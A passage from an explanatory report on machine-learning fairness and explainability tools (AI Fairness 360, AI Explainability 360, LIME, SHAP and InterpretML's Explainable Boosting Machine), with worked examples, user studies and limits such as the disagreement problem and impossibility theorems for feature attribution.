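One illustration of the method uses age in the German Credit data. Dividing people into "young" and "old" hides differences within each group, and the method would single out ages 17 to 27 among the young and 43 to 58 among the old. The other illustration uses records of police stops in Connecticut. The ratio of the search rate for Black and Hispanic people to the rate for the privileged group was higher in Hartford County than in Middlesex and other counties, so the method would single out Hartford County.

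The developer can use the same idea to get closer to the criteria behind the two lending rules by splitting applicants into those who work more than 40 hours and those who don't. The hours rule approves everyone in the first group and nobody in the second, so the gap in approval rates between men and women is zero in both. If education is unrelated to working hours, the sex rule still approves about 30% of women and 45% of men in each group. The gap disappears only for the hours rule, which suggests that this rule depends on hours or on something closely related to them. A classifier that used job title could produce a similar pattern if managers work the longest hours. To find out whether the model uses hours themselves, the developer has to edit the hours and rerun it.

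Small groups also make the gap unreliable. If a county has ten women and ten men, and a rule approves each person with a probability of 37.5%, the approval rates for women and men will differ by at least 0.2 about half the time. A search through many counties will therefore find large gaps that are due only to chance.

Later versions of the toolkit added searches of this kind. OECD's *AI Fairness 360 (AIF360)* lists a "bias scan", which looks through combinations of feature values for subgroups where predictions and outcomes diverge. Trusted-AI's *AIF360 v0.6.1 Release Notes* (2024) announce FACTS, which uses counterfactuals to compare subgroups.

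### What happened when people tried it

IBM also built a web demonstration that requires no programming. In early mock-ups, users chose a dataset, one or two protected attributes, and one of up to five metrics. Bellamy and colleagues found that this overwhelmed even people familiar with AI, because it required choices "they were not yet equipped to make." In the simplified version, users choose one of three datasets, and the site shows five metrics for two protected attributes, with colours marking which values count as fair. Users can then pick a mitigation algorithm and compare the results before and after.

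This makes the demonstration easier but leaves the hard choices until the user installs the library and loads other data. The project's description warns that working out which metrics and algorithms suit a given case "may be confusing" and refers readers to separate guidance.

*Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022) reports interviews in which industry practitioners thought aloud while using existing fairness toolkits. *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering* (2025) gives the number of practitioners as 11 and adds that beginners found the tools challenging. Participants wanted the toolkits to include better teaching material on fairness concepts. IBM's early mock-ups had a similar problem, because people can't choose among five metrics without knowing what they mean.

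Other studies found more practical obstacles. In *Landscape and Gaps in Open Source Fairness Toolkits* (2021), Lee presented work with Jatinder Singh on whether such toolkits suit commercial use. Thirunahari's slides on Lee and Singh's paper, titled *The Landscape and Gaps in Open Source Fairness Toolkits*, list compatibility problems, poor integration with other tools and inadequate documentation and support. For *Towards Fairness in Practice* (2021), researchers asked 20 practitioners to make decisions with fairness toolkits in a simulated scenario. According to *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering*, this study pointed to a need for toolkits that handle more types of model and fit more easily into existing work.

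Many teams don't encounter these obstacles because they don't use fairness techniques. In *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), 11 of 26 interviewees had none in place, and 16 prioritized functional features over fairness.

### AI Explainability 360

A year after AI Fairness 360, IBM released AI Explainability 360, a companion toolkit for examining what a model relies on, which fairness metrics don't measure. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) describes the toolkit, which began with eight explanation methods. Version 0.2.0 added LIME and SHAP, two feature attribution methods that the next section covers.

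To help users choose, Arya and colleagues arranged the methods in a small decision tree. It asks, among other things, whether the user wants to understand the data or the model, a single prediction or the model's overall behaviour, and whether the user wants a readable model or an account of an existing one. They follow three imaginary people at a bank through the tree:

- A loan officer wants to check one recommendation and arrives at ProtoDash, which finds similar past applicants.
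- A rejected applicant wants to know what to change and arrives at the Contrastive Explanations Method. It looks for the smallest additions to the application that would change the decision, and for the smallest part of it that would be enough to keep the decision as it is.
- An executive wants an overview and arrives at ProfWeight, which uses a neural network to improve a simpler model that people can read.

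The applicant's question is the one that would distinguish the two lending rules, because the relevant change is working longer hours under one and getting more education under the other. The executive's approach is riskier because ProfWeight produces a second model, which may rely on different features from the original.

The toolkit also has two metrics for judging explanations. One, called faithfulness, replaces one feature at a time with a neutral value and records the model's probability for the class it originally predicted. The score is φ = −ρ(θ, p), where θ lists the importance the explanation gave each feature, p lists the recorded probabilities and ρ is their correlation. If the importances are 3, 2 and 1 and the probabilities fall to 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the correlation is −1 and the score is 1, the highest possible. The user has to choose the neutral value. Zero may be reasonable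 for a pixel, but an age of zero can create an impossible record of the kind that also distorts partial dependence plots.

*AI Explainability 360* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2021) reports several cases from the first two years. In one, a company's IT division had a classifier that sorted customer complaints with almost 95% accuracy, but staff distrusted it because nobody could explain its errors. The division's experts judged about 80% of the contrastive explanations of these errors reasonable, compared with 40% for an earlier method that resembled LIME. This is weak evidence that the explanations were correct, since an explanation can sound reasonable and still misstate what the classifier relied on.

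A competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO came closer to testing this. Data scientists saw explanations without the model's predictions and had to work out those predictions. IBM won with a model made of two rules, each with three conditions. It was 72% accurate, while the best models reached about 74%. The explanation was the model itself, so it couldn't misrepresent how the model worked.

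Interpretable Model Differencing, a method in version 0.3.0, suits the lending example well. Trusted-AI's *Releases*, the project's version history, describes it as finding rules for the cases in which two classifiers disagree. Given the hours rule and the sex rule, it could in principle return conditions such as "a man who works 35 hours and has 14 years of education", an applicant only the sex rule approves. It needs only the training data and a way to run both models.

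### Upkeep and demands on the user

IBM donated both toolkits to a Linux Foundation body, as LF AI Foundation's *3 Trusted AI Toolkits Join LF AI as Newest Incubation Projects* (2020) announced. AI Fairness 360 has since grown to 15 mitigation algorithms and gained an R version, but development has slowed. The latest release, 0.6.1, dates from April 2024 according to piwheels' *aif360*, and PyPI, the main index of Python packages, still listed it as the newest in October 2026. Good First Issue's *Trusted-AI/AIF360* recorded a code change in November 2025 and 210 open issues. The newest release of AI Explainability 360 is still 0.3.0.

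Many similar projects have fared worse. *What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?* (Mim, Vares and colleagues, 2025) examined 61 open-source fairness projects and classed only about a third as active. It found that 53% became inactive within three years.

The two toolkits place different demands on their users:

| Demand | AI Fairness 360 | AI Explainability 360 |
|---|---|---|
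| Access to the model | None for the metrics; mitigation may need the training data or procedure | From the ability to run the model to its internals, depending on the method |
| Programming | Python or R, except in the web demonstration | Python, except in the web demonstration |
| Computing time | Very little for the basic metrics; more for algorithms that require retraining | Varies by method |
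| Statistical knowledge | Enough to choose among dozens of metrics that can conflict | Enough to choose a method and recognise its limits |
| Knowledge of the subject area | Which groups to compare and which gaps matter | Whether the features in an explanation are acceptable reasons |

An outside auditor can compute the approval-rate metrics from just a list of past decisions and each person's group, even for a model that the What-If Tool could not load. The group information can be hard to get, since an organisation that never recorded race or sex cannot compare outcomes by them. Equal opportunity difference also requires actual outcomes, and a lender doesn't normally find out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, so it can't calculate the true positive rate for everyone who applied.

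AI Fairness 360 can also be a nuisance to install because it requires particular versions of many other packages. Its developers strongly recommend a separate Python environment to avoid conflicts. AI Explainability 360 had similar conflicts among its own methods, and version 0.3.0 lets users install only the methods they need.

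## LIME and SHAP: dividing a prediction among the input features

LIME and SHAP give every feature a number for its contribution to a single prediction. With the What-If Tool, a developer tests one feature at a time, and the metrics in AI Fairness 360 don't test features. LIME and SHAP both switch parts of the input on and off in many combinations, run the model on each, and fit an explanation to the outputs. They appeal to developers largely because they work on almost any classifier.

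### How LIME works

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. The idea is that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply near one particular input. LIME fits a small linear model to that neighbourhood in five steps:

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as words in a text or patches of similar pixels in an image. A 1 means that a part is present and a 0 that it is missing.
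2. Make thousands of altered copies, each with a random selection of parts removed. In an image, grey replaces the missing patches.
3. Run the original model on every copy and record its score.
4. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original, using π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is the distance between the original x and the copy z, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls off.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the scores from the 1s and 0s, with errors on close copies counting more. Its coefficients are the explanation.

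Ribeiro and colleagues write the whole procedure as one objective:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)]

Here f is the original model and g is a candidate from a family G of simple models. L measures how badly g imitates f near x. For linear models, L is the weighted squared error, Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))², where z′ is the list of 1s and 0s for copy z. Ω penalizes complexity. In the paper, Ω is zero if g uses at most K parts and infinite otherwise, which keeps the explanation short enough to read.

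As an example, take an invented spam filter and a message containing two suspicious words, A and B. The filter's score is 0.80 with both words, 0.40 with only A, 0.30 with only B and 0.20 with neither. Suppose the closeness weight halves with each word removed, so the four versions have weights of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25. The best-fitting linear model is then

g = 0.07 + 0.40 × A + 0.30 × B

and LIME credits A with 0.40 and B with 0.30. The sum for the full message is 0.77, slightly below the true 0.80, because the words raise the score more together than separately and a linear model can't express that. If the weight instead fell to a tenth with each removed word, the credits would be 0.47 and 0.37. The filter hasn't changed, only the user's choice of σ.

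The choice of parts also limits what LIME can find. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". Removing patches can't reveal this criterion, because the tone covers the whole image.

To check LIME against known answers, the researchers trained classifiers that were simple enough to read directly and used at most ten words for any book or DVD review. LIME's explanations recovered more than 90% of the words the classifiers used.

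### Huskies, wolves and snow

In the best-known demonstration of LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a deliberately flawed classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They chose 20 training photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier output "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

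The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions, eight of which were correct. In the other two, the classifier labelled a wolf without snow "husky" and a husky in snow "wolf". The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered the same questions. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

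| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a possible criterion | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This made a strong case for explanation tools, but the study's design probably overstates LIME's benefit somewhat. No comparison group looked at the photographs a second time without explanations, so some of the improvement may have come from the second look. The two errors also made the role of the snow easy to guess, and nearly half the students had thought of it before they saw the explanations. A developer whose test photographs all had the usual backgrounds would have seen no errors and had less reason to be suspicious.

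The same paper describes a flaw that nobody planted. A classifier sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "atheism" with 94.0% test accuracy. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from message headers. That word appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. On new web pages about the two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was only 57.3%. Retraining it without many of the misleading words lowered accuracy on the original test posts to 88.6% but raised it on the web pages to 69.0%.

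Ribeiro and colleagues showed explanations from both versions to people recruited online, who knew something about religion but were not machine learning experts. They were good at picking the version that would work better in the real world, even though the other had higher test accuracy. In another experiment, similar participants marked words for deletion and the researchers retrained the classifier without them. Three rounds of this took about 11 minutes and produced a classifier that did much better on the web pages. People therefore don't need to know machine learning to recognise a shortcut made of ordinary words when an explanation shows it to them.

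Ribeiro and colleagues also provide SP-LIME, a procedure for choosing which predictions to examine. It selects a few explanations that together cover as many of the important features as possible. This worked better than picking at random, but the procedure has to generate an explanation for every candidate record before it can select any. At three seconds per record, 5,000 records would take just over four hours.

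### The Shapley value

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, noticed that LIME and five other methods all produce explanations of the same form: a base value plus one number for each feature that is present. They asked which numbers would satisfy three conditions:

- Local accuracy: the base value and the attributions add up exactly to the model's output. The LIME explanation of the spam filter fails this, with 0.77 instead of 0.80.
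- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the input gets zero.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before in every combination, its attribution doesn't fall.

The Shapley values are the only set of numbers that satisfies all three. The game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide a payout among cooperating players. Lundberg and Lee called their version SHAP, for SHapley Additive exPlanations. In SHAP, the players are the features, and the payout is the difference between the model's output and the base value.

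To calculate them, reveal the features to the model one at a time and record how much each one moves the score. The spam filter's score is 0.20 with neither feature known, 0.40 with A, 0.30 with B and 0.80 with both. How much credit a feature gets depends on the order, so the Shapley value is the average over all orders:

| Order | Credit to A | Credit to B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20 | 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40 |
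| B, then A | 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50 | 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.25 |

The attributions add up to 0.60, which is exactly the rise from 0.20 to 0.80.

Averaging over orders follows from a few simple requirements. Sarpong and Commey (2026) sketch the argument in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of such methods. The rise of 0.60 has three parts: 0.20 that A produces alone, 0.10 that B produces alone, and 0.30 that appears only when both are present. A feature that adds nothing to a part should get none of it, so A gets the whole 0.20 and B the whole 0.10. Features that play identical roles should get equal shares, so each gets half of the 0.30. A feature's total credit should be the sum of its credits for the parts, so A must get 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.35 and B must get 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.25. With more features, the same reasoning divides each joint part equally among the features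 it requires.

The equal split is a rule for sharing credit and doesn't describe anything inside the filter. Half of the total rise occurs only when both words are present, but the attributions of 0.35 and 0.25 don't show this. A filter in which A always added 0.35 and B always added 0.25 would get the same attributions.

For M features, the general formula is

φ_i = Σ [|S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

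where the sum runs over every subset S of the other features, |S| is the number of features in S and v(S) is the model's score when only those features are known. The last bracket is what feature i adds to S. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. In the example, A comes after nothing in one of the two orders and after B in the other, so both weights are 1/2.

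### Why 14 features need 16,384 subsets

The formula requires v(S) for every subset of the features. Each of the 14 features in the Adult income data is either in a subset or out of it, so there are 2^14 = 16,384 subsets. (Grouping by subset already greatly reduces the work, since there are about 87 billion orders.) Each v(S) is usually an average over a set of background records, as explained below. With 100 background records, an exact explanation of one person's prediction takes about 1.6 million runs of the model, and every additional feature doubles that number.

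KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, tests only a sample of the subsets and fits a linear model to the scores, much as LIME does. The difference is in the weights. A subset with s of the M features gets the weight

(M − 1) / [C(M, s) × s × (M − s)]

where C(M, s) is the number of subsets of that size. With 14 features, a subset containing one feature or 13 features gets 924 times the weight of a subset containing seven. LIME, by contrast, gives the most weight to nearly complete inputs and little to nearly empty ones. For the empty and full subsets the formula gives an infinite weight, so the fitted model has to match their scores exactly.

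For the spam filter, these rules fix the base value at 0.20 and the sum of the attributions at 0.60. The two remaining subsets, A alone and B alone, have equal weights. Fitting each one exactly would give attributions of 0.20 and 0.10, leaving 0.30 to allocate. Splitting it equally minimizes the squared error and again gives 0.35 and 0.25. Lundberg and Lee prove that the fit always equals the Shapley values if it uses every subset. If it uses only a sample of subsets, the result is an estimate, and a second run can give slightly different numbers.

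TreeSHAP computes exact values without going through the subsets one by one, but only for models made of decision trees. Each leaf of a tree depends on only the features tested on the way to it. The algorithm works down the tree once, keeping track of how subsets of each size would divide among the branches. Sarpong and Commey give its running time as proportional to T × L × D² for T trees with L leaves each and depth D. For 100 trees with 32 leaves each and a depth of five, that is 80,000 basic steps, and adding columns to the table doesn't increase the number of steps unless the trees grow.

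### What it means for a feature to be absent

Deleting a word from a message is easy, but most models that use tabular data can't run if a value, such as a person's age, is missing. SHAP therefore fills in the absent features with values from background data and averages the resulting scores. The user has to choose the background data and decide whether the filled-in values should respect correlations between features, and both choices change the attributions.

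The choice of background data changes the attributions in the invented income model from the start of this report, score = −8 + 0.04 × age + 0.4 × years of education. Lundberg and Lee show that for a linear model with independent features, a feature's attribution is its weight times the difference between the person's value and the background average. For a 40-year-old with 13 years of education, a background with an average age of 38 and 10 years of education gives age an attribution of 0.04 × 2 = 0.08 and education 0.4 × 3 = 1.20. A background of university graduates with an average age of 40 and 17 years of education gives age an attribution of 0 and education 0.4 × (−4) = −1.60.

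Education therefore counts strongly in this person's favour or strongly against, depending on the comparison. Both explanations are correct, because one explains why the score is higher than most people's and the other explains why it is lower than a typical graduate's. If a chart doesn't name the background data, readers can't tell which explanation it shows.

As an example of correlated features, suppose a table has two columns, "married" and "has a spouse", that always agree. Half the people are married. The model uses only the "married" column and outputs 0.6 for a married person and 0.2 for anyone else, so its average output is 0.4. The explanation for a married person has to divide the 0.2 difference between 0.6 and the average between the two columns.

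- If SHAP fills in absent features without regard to the known ones, knowing only "has a spouse" leaves the average at 0.4, because the model never reads that column. "Married" gets the whole 0.2 and "has a spouse" gets zero. Researchers call this interventional SHAP.
- If SHAP fills in only values that fit the known ones, knowing "has a spouse" implies that the person is married and raises the expected output to 0.6. Each column then gets 0.1. This is conditional SHAP.

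Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP conditionally, as *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) also notes, but their KernelSHAP calculation assumes that features are independent, so it in effect computes the interventional version. TreeSHAP has two modes, one interventional and one based on the paths the training data takes through the trees. Users who accept the default settings may not realise they had a choice.

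Specialists disagree about which version is better. Sarpong and Commey report that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the interventional version for almost all purposes, while Aas, Jullum and Løland object that it runs the model on combinations that never occur, such as a married person without a spouse. The partial dependence plots in the What-If Tool have the same weakness. The interventional version still seems better for a developer who wants to know what a classifier relies on, because the conditional version can give credit to a column the model never uses, as happened with body mass index in the health survey example. That could lead the developer to fix the wrong thing.

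### What the methods demand

LIME and KernelSHAP need to run the model on new inputs but don't need access to its internals. KernelSHAP also needs background data, and TreeSHAP needs access to the model's trees. All three require some programming, usually a short Python script, and neither LIME nor SHAP has a point-and-click interface comparable to the What-If Tool's.

Computing time depends mostly on how slow the model is. On a laptop in 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed under three seconds to explain one prediction of a random forest with 1,000 trees, using 5,000 altered copies of the input. Explaining one image prediction from Google's Inception neural network took around ten minutes.

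LIME and SHAP require more statistical knowledge than their simple bar charts suggest. A LIME user has to choose σ, K and the number of copies, and a SHAP user has to choose the background data and how to treat correlations. The software has defaults for most of these choices, so it produces a chart whether or not the user understands them. A later section covers an experiment on how data scientists read SHAP charts. Users also need to know the subject. LIME can highlight snow or the word "Posting", but a person has to recognise that snow has nothing to do with wolves and "Posting" has nothing to do with atheism.

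### When explanations disagree

In the spam example, LIME gave the two words 0.40 and 0.30, and SHAP gave them 0.35 and 0.25, so both methods ranked the words in the same order. With real models, the methods often disagree on the ranking, and even on whether a feature counts for or against a prediction. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) examines how often this happens and what practitioners do about it.

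Researchers interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies who regularly used methods like LIME and SHAP. Of these, 22 said they almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They were concerned when the methods picked different top features, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs, but not when only the numbers differed, since the methods use different scales. One recalled a loan denial for which one explanation showed bankruptcy counting towards the denial and another showed it counting against the denial.

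The researchers turned these complaints into measures. Feature agreement, for example, is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement counts only the shared features that are in the same position in both. If one method's top three are age, prior crimes and sex, and another's are prior crimes, age and race, feature agreement is 2/3 and rank agreement is zero.

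They then compared six methods, including LIME and KernelSHAP, on four datasets. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS records, which have only seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for some defendants. Disagreement was stronger on the German Credit data, which have 20 features, and severe for news articles, where rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs. But on photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Both methods used the same large patches, which probably increased their agreement.

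In a separate study, 25 researchers and practitioners looked at pairs of conflicting explanations and said which one they would rely on. When they saw a disagreement and KernelSHAP was one of the options, they chose it 66.7% of the time. A third of the reasons they gave for their choices concerned the method's theory or publication date, and another third were that one explanation better fitted their intuition. Fourteen participants had met such disagreements in their own work. Half of them used rules of thumb, such as choosing a favourite method or the one with the best documentation, 36% had no way of resolving the disagreements, and 14% used a measure of how well an explanation matches the model.

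Judging explanations by intuition is particularly risky when looking for shortcuts that a classifier has learned. It is more plausible that a classifier recognises wolves by their fur than by the snow, but in the husky experiment the fur explanation would have been wrong. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, notes that a strange explanation may come from a faulty model or a faulty explanation method, and that people can't tell which by looking at it.

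Defenders of these methods reply that many disagreements aren't errors. In the marriage example, interventional and conditional SHAP gave different answers because they measured different things about the same model. Sarpong and Commey recommend several checks before concluding that two methods conflict. Both methods should explain the same output, use the same features, treat absent features in the same way and compare the person against the same background. The user should also rerun each method with more samples to see how much of the difference is noise. This is good advice, but following it takes more statistical knowledge than picking a favourite method, and it can't reconcile methods built to measure different things.

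*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes another response, making agreement between explanation methods part of the model's training objective. This approach gives users fewer conflicts to resolve, but two methods can agree and both be misleading. It also doesn't help a developer whose model is already in use.

When explanations disagree, measuring the quality of each would be a more principled way to choose between them, but a practitioner would first have to pick one of many measures. Dembinsky and colleagues found 362 publications that introduce or use such measures, and sorted the measures into 41 groups.

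### What an attribution can't tell the user

A more fundamental objection is that users may want to know something that even a correctly calculated Shapley value doesn't measure. In an example that Lundberg and Lee used to support SHAP, an invented sickness score is 2 for a patient with both a fever and a cough, 5 for a patient with only one of them and 0 for a patient with neither. For a patient with both, whichever symptom is counted first adds 5 and the other subtracts 3, so each gets an attribution of (5 − 3)/2 = 1. When Lundberg and Lee asked people to divide the credit, the people's answers agreed with SHAP much more than with competing methods. But without the fever, the patient's score would rise from 2 to 5, so it is wrong to read the +1 for fever as meaning that the score would fall.

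*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for a wide class of models, any attribution method that is both complete and linear can make this kind of mistake. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the background data. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks that a later section covers.

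The theorem concerns a user who looks at a feature's attribution and tries to decide between two possibilities about the model near one input, for example whether raising the feature would increase or decrease the output. Sensitivity and specificity are the probabilities of answering correctly when one or the other possibility is true, taken for the worst-case model. The result is that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

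for any rule the user might apply. Someone who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin has a sensitivity of 0.5 and a specificity of 0.5, which already reaches this limit.

The reason is easiest to see in a model with a single feature. The feature's SHAP value is the model's output for this person minus the average output over the background data. If both are 0.5, the attribution is zero, but the output could be rising steeply, falling steeply or flat at this person's value, since the average depends mostly on the output at other values. More generally, Bilodeau and colleagues show how to give the attribution any value by changing the model's behaviour further from the person while keeping its behaviour nearby fixed. A model whose output rises near the person and one whose output falls there can therefore have the same attribution, and no rule based on the attribution can distinguish them.

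In the What-If Tool's capital gain example, the person's gain was near the bottom of a dip in the neural network's curve of score against gain. If the gain is the only feature treated as unknown, its attribution is negative, because the score is below the average for other gains. But the user can't tell from the negative attribution that raising the gain would raise the score.

The theorem requires models flexible enough to bend in the necessary places, as most neural networks are, and background data with some values outside the neighbourhood of interest. It doesn't apply to linear models, where a user can find a feature's weight by dividing its attribution by the difference between the person's value and the background average, unless that difference is zero. Even in a linear model, the sign of the attribution alone doesn't show whether increasing a feature raises or lowers the score. Education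 got −1.60 in the comparison with university graduates, although more education raises the score. The theorem also describes the worst case, and attributions might be more informative for a model trained on real data.

To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. For 20 inputs per dataset, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the model's output. They then checked whether the attributions could predict whether raising the feature increased the output and whether the output was especially sensitive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. LIME and simpler methods based on the model's slope did much better on some of the table datasets, but every method was close to guessing on images.

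These results count against using SHAP to predict the effect of a small edit to the input, which is what the experiments tested. They don't show that SHAP's numbers are wrong, because SHAP measures how a prediction differs from the average over the background data. The image tests also treated single pixels as features, and developers don't generally look for shortcuts one pixel at a time. But people do use SHAP to judge the effects of edits. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that interpreted Shapley values close to zero as showing that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the estimated survival benefit.

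Their alternative is to define the question exactly and then test the model directly. For example, a developer might want to know whether a ten-pixel watermark affects a classifier. If the output can't change faster than the input, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect a change of more than 1% in the output with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, so this works only once the developer suspects particular features. A developer can sensibly use LIME or SHAP to find those features, then edit the input to test them. In the husky example, the developer would replace the snow with grass and run the classifier again.

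Galinkin (2022) points out in *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* that people can also deliberately manipulate attributions. An explanation supplied by a model's owner is therefore weak evidence that the model is sound.

### What a sound report should state

Many of these problems are worse when a report includes a chart but omits the choices behind it. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method depends on such choices, which they sort into five kinds: what it means for a feature to be absent, what the input is compared with, how the method alters the input, what path it follows from the comparison to the input, and how it passes credit back through a network's layers. The last two matter mainly for methods that use the internals of neural networks.

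They turn this into a checklist of ten items. The right-hand column below follows their illustration, a TreeSHAP explanation of a credit-risk model.

| What to report | Illustration |
|---|---|
| 1. The model and the exact output explained | Boosted decision trees; one applicant's probability of default |
| 2. What counts as a feature, and any processing for display | The 14 columns of the table |
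| 3. The background data | 1,000 records from the training data |
| 4. How the method fills in absent features | Interventional |
| 5. How it goes through the subsets | The exact TreeSHAP calculation |
| 6. Which mathematical properties hold | Local accuracy, missingness, consistency and Shapley's original conditions |
| 7. Approximation error, random seeds and uncertainty | None, since the calculation is exact |
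| 8. A check that the explanation depends on what the model learned | Attributions change almost completely when the model's parameters are random |
| 9. A measure of faithfulness and a measure of stability | An error of 0.012 in predicting the effect of small random changes |
| 10. Known problems that apply | Income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71 |

The first item matters because a chart of effects on the score can look quite different from a chart of effects on the probability. In the income model, an extra year of education always adds 0.4 to the score, but its effect on the probability depends on the person's starting score. The eighth item guards against explanations that look convincing whatever the model has learned.

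Sarpong and Commey present the checklist as a proposal, not an agreed standard, and their own illustration omits the stability measure that item 9 requires. Filling in the checklist for a simple table of applicants takes only a few lines. The faithfulness measures in item 9 usually average over many changes to the input, so anyone who reports that a model relies on one particular feature should also report what happened to the prediction when they changed that feature.

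## InterpretML: training a model that can be read directly

InterpretML, Microsoft's Python package, includes LIME and partial dependence plots, but its main contribution is a glass-box model, the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM). A developer trains an EBM in place of a neural network or a large collection of decision trees, then reads its criteria from a set of curves, one for each feature. LIME and SHAP instead compute explanations for a classifier after it has been trained, without changing it.

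### The additive formula

An EBM is a kind of generalized additive model, which Nori and colleagues write as

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ f_j(x_j)

For a two-class classifier, E[y] is the probability p of the positive class. β₀ is a fixed baseline, and f_j is a function of feature j alone. The link function g converts p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), a scale on which contributions can be added.

The invented income model has this form, but both of its functions are straight lines. A generalized additive model can also use curved functions, so one of them could reproduce the dip in the capital gain curve that the What-If Tool showed.

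The formula can't express a feature whose effect depends on another feature. EBMs therefore add functions of selected pairs:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ f_j(x_j) + Σ f_ij(x_i, x_j)

The user sees each pair as a heat map. In the spam example, two words raised the score by 0.30 more together than separately, and SHAP split that amount between them. This model would instead put it in a separate term for the pair. The model still cannot capture effects that require three or more features at once.

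### Training one feature at a time

Boosting builds a model from many small decision trees, each of which corrects some of the error that the earlier ones left. Ordinary boosting lets a tree use any features. An EBM restricts this, in two stages that SelfExplainML's *Explainable Boosting Machines* sets out:

1. Fit a shallow tree to the current errors using only the first feature, and add a small fraction of its output to that feature's curve. Do the same for the second feature and so on down the list, then start again at the top.
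2. Search the remaining errors for pairs of features that would explain them, and fit functions of the best pairs.

Nori and colleagues recommend 5,000 passes through the features and a learning rate of 0.01 for the best results. They also recommend training on 100 resampled versions of the data and using the variation between these runs to calculate error bars for each curve.

The small fraction matters when features overlap. In the table where the columns "married" and "has a spouse" always agree, suppose marriage adds 1.0 to the log-odds. If the algorithm fitted the first column completely before moving on, that column would get the whole effect and the other none. With a learning rate of 0.01, the first column gets 0.01, the second gets 1% of the remaining 0.99, and the algorithm keeps alternating between them. They end up with about 0.503 and 0.497, so the order of the columns hardly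 matters.

### Reading a curve and adding up a prediction

In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) trained a model of this type to predict which pneumonia patients would die, using hospital records with 46 features for 14,199 patients. Each feature's curve averages zero over the training data, so a positive value means that the feature raises a patient's risk above the baseline. An increase of one point multiplies the odds of dying by about 2.7. The curve for age is flat at −0.27 up to age 50, crosses zero at about 70, and reaches +0.20 at 82 and +0.35 at 86.

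The example below is an 86-year-old patient with asthma and a temperature above 41.5°C, whose other features add up to zero. The baseline corresponds to a 10% risk. The values for age and temperature come from the paper, where the fever adds at least one point, and the value for asthma is invented.

| Term | Contribution to the log-odds |
|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.197 |
| Age 86 | +0.35 |
| Temperature above 41.5°C | +1.00 |
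| Asthma | −0.30 |
| Total | −1.147 |

The probability of death is 1/(1 + e^1.147) = 0.24. This table is the model's entire calculation for the patient. The age curve is the part of the model that handles age, whereas a partial dependence plot summarises the outputs of a separate model.

Readers still have to judge which details of a curve are real. The age curve has small jumps at 67 and 86 and falls after 100. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the jump at 67 may reflect retirement and changes in insurance. They think the fall after 100 is probably not real, because the data include very few patients that old and the error bars there are wide.

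### The asthma rule

The pneumonia records came from a research project in the mid-1990s that wanted to predict patients' risk before hospitals decided whether to admit them. High-risk patients would go to hospital and low-risk patients would get treatment as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived, so guessing scores 0.5.)

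The project also tried a system that learns readable rules. It was less accurate, but one of the rules it learned was that pneumonia patients with asthma had a *lower* risk of dying than other patients.

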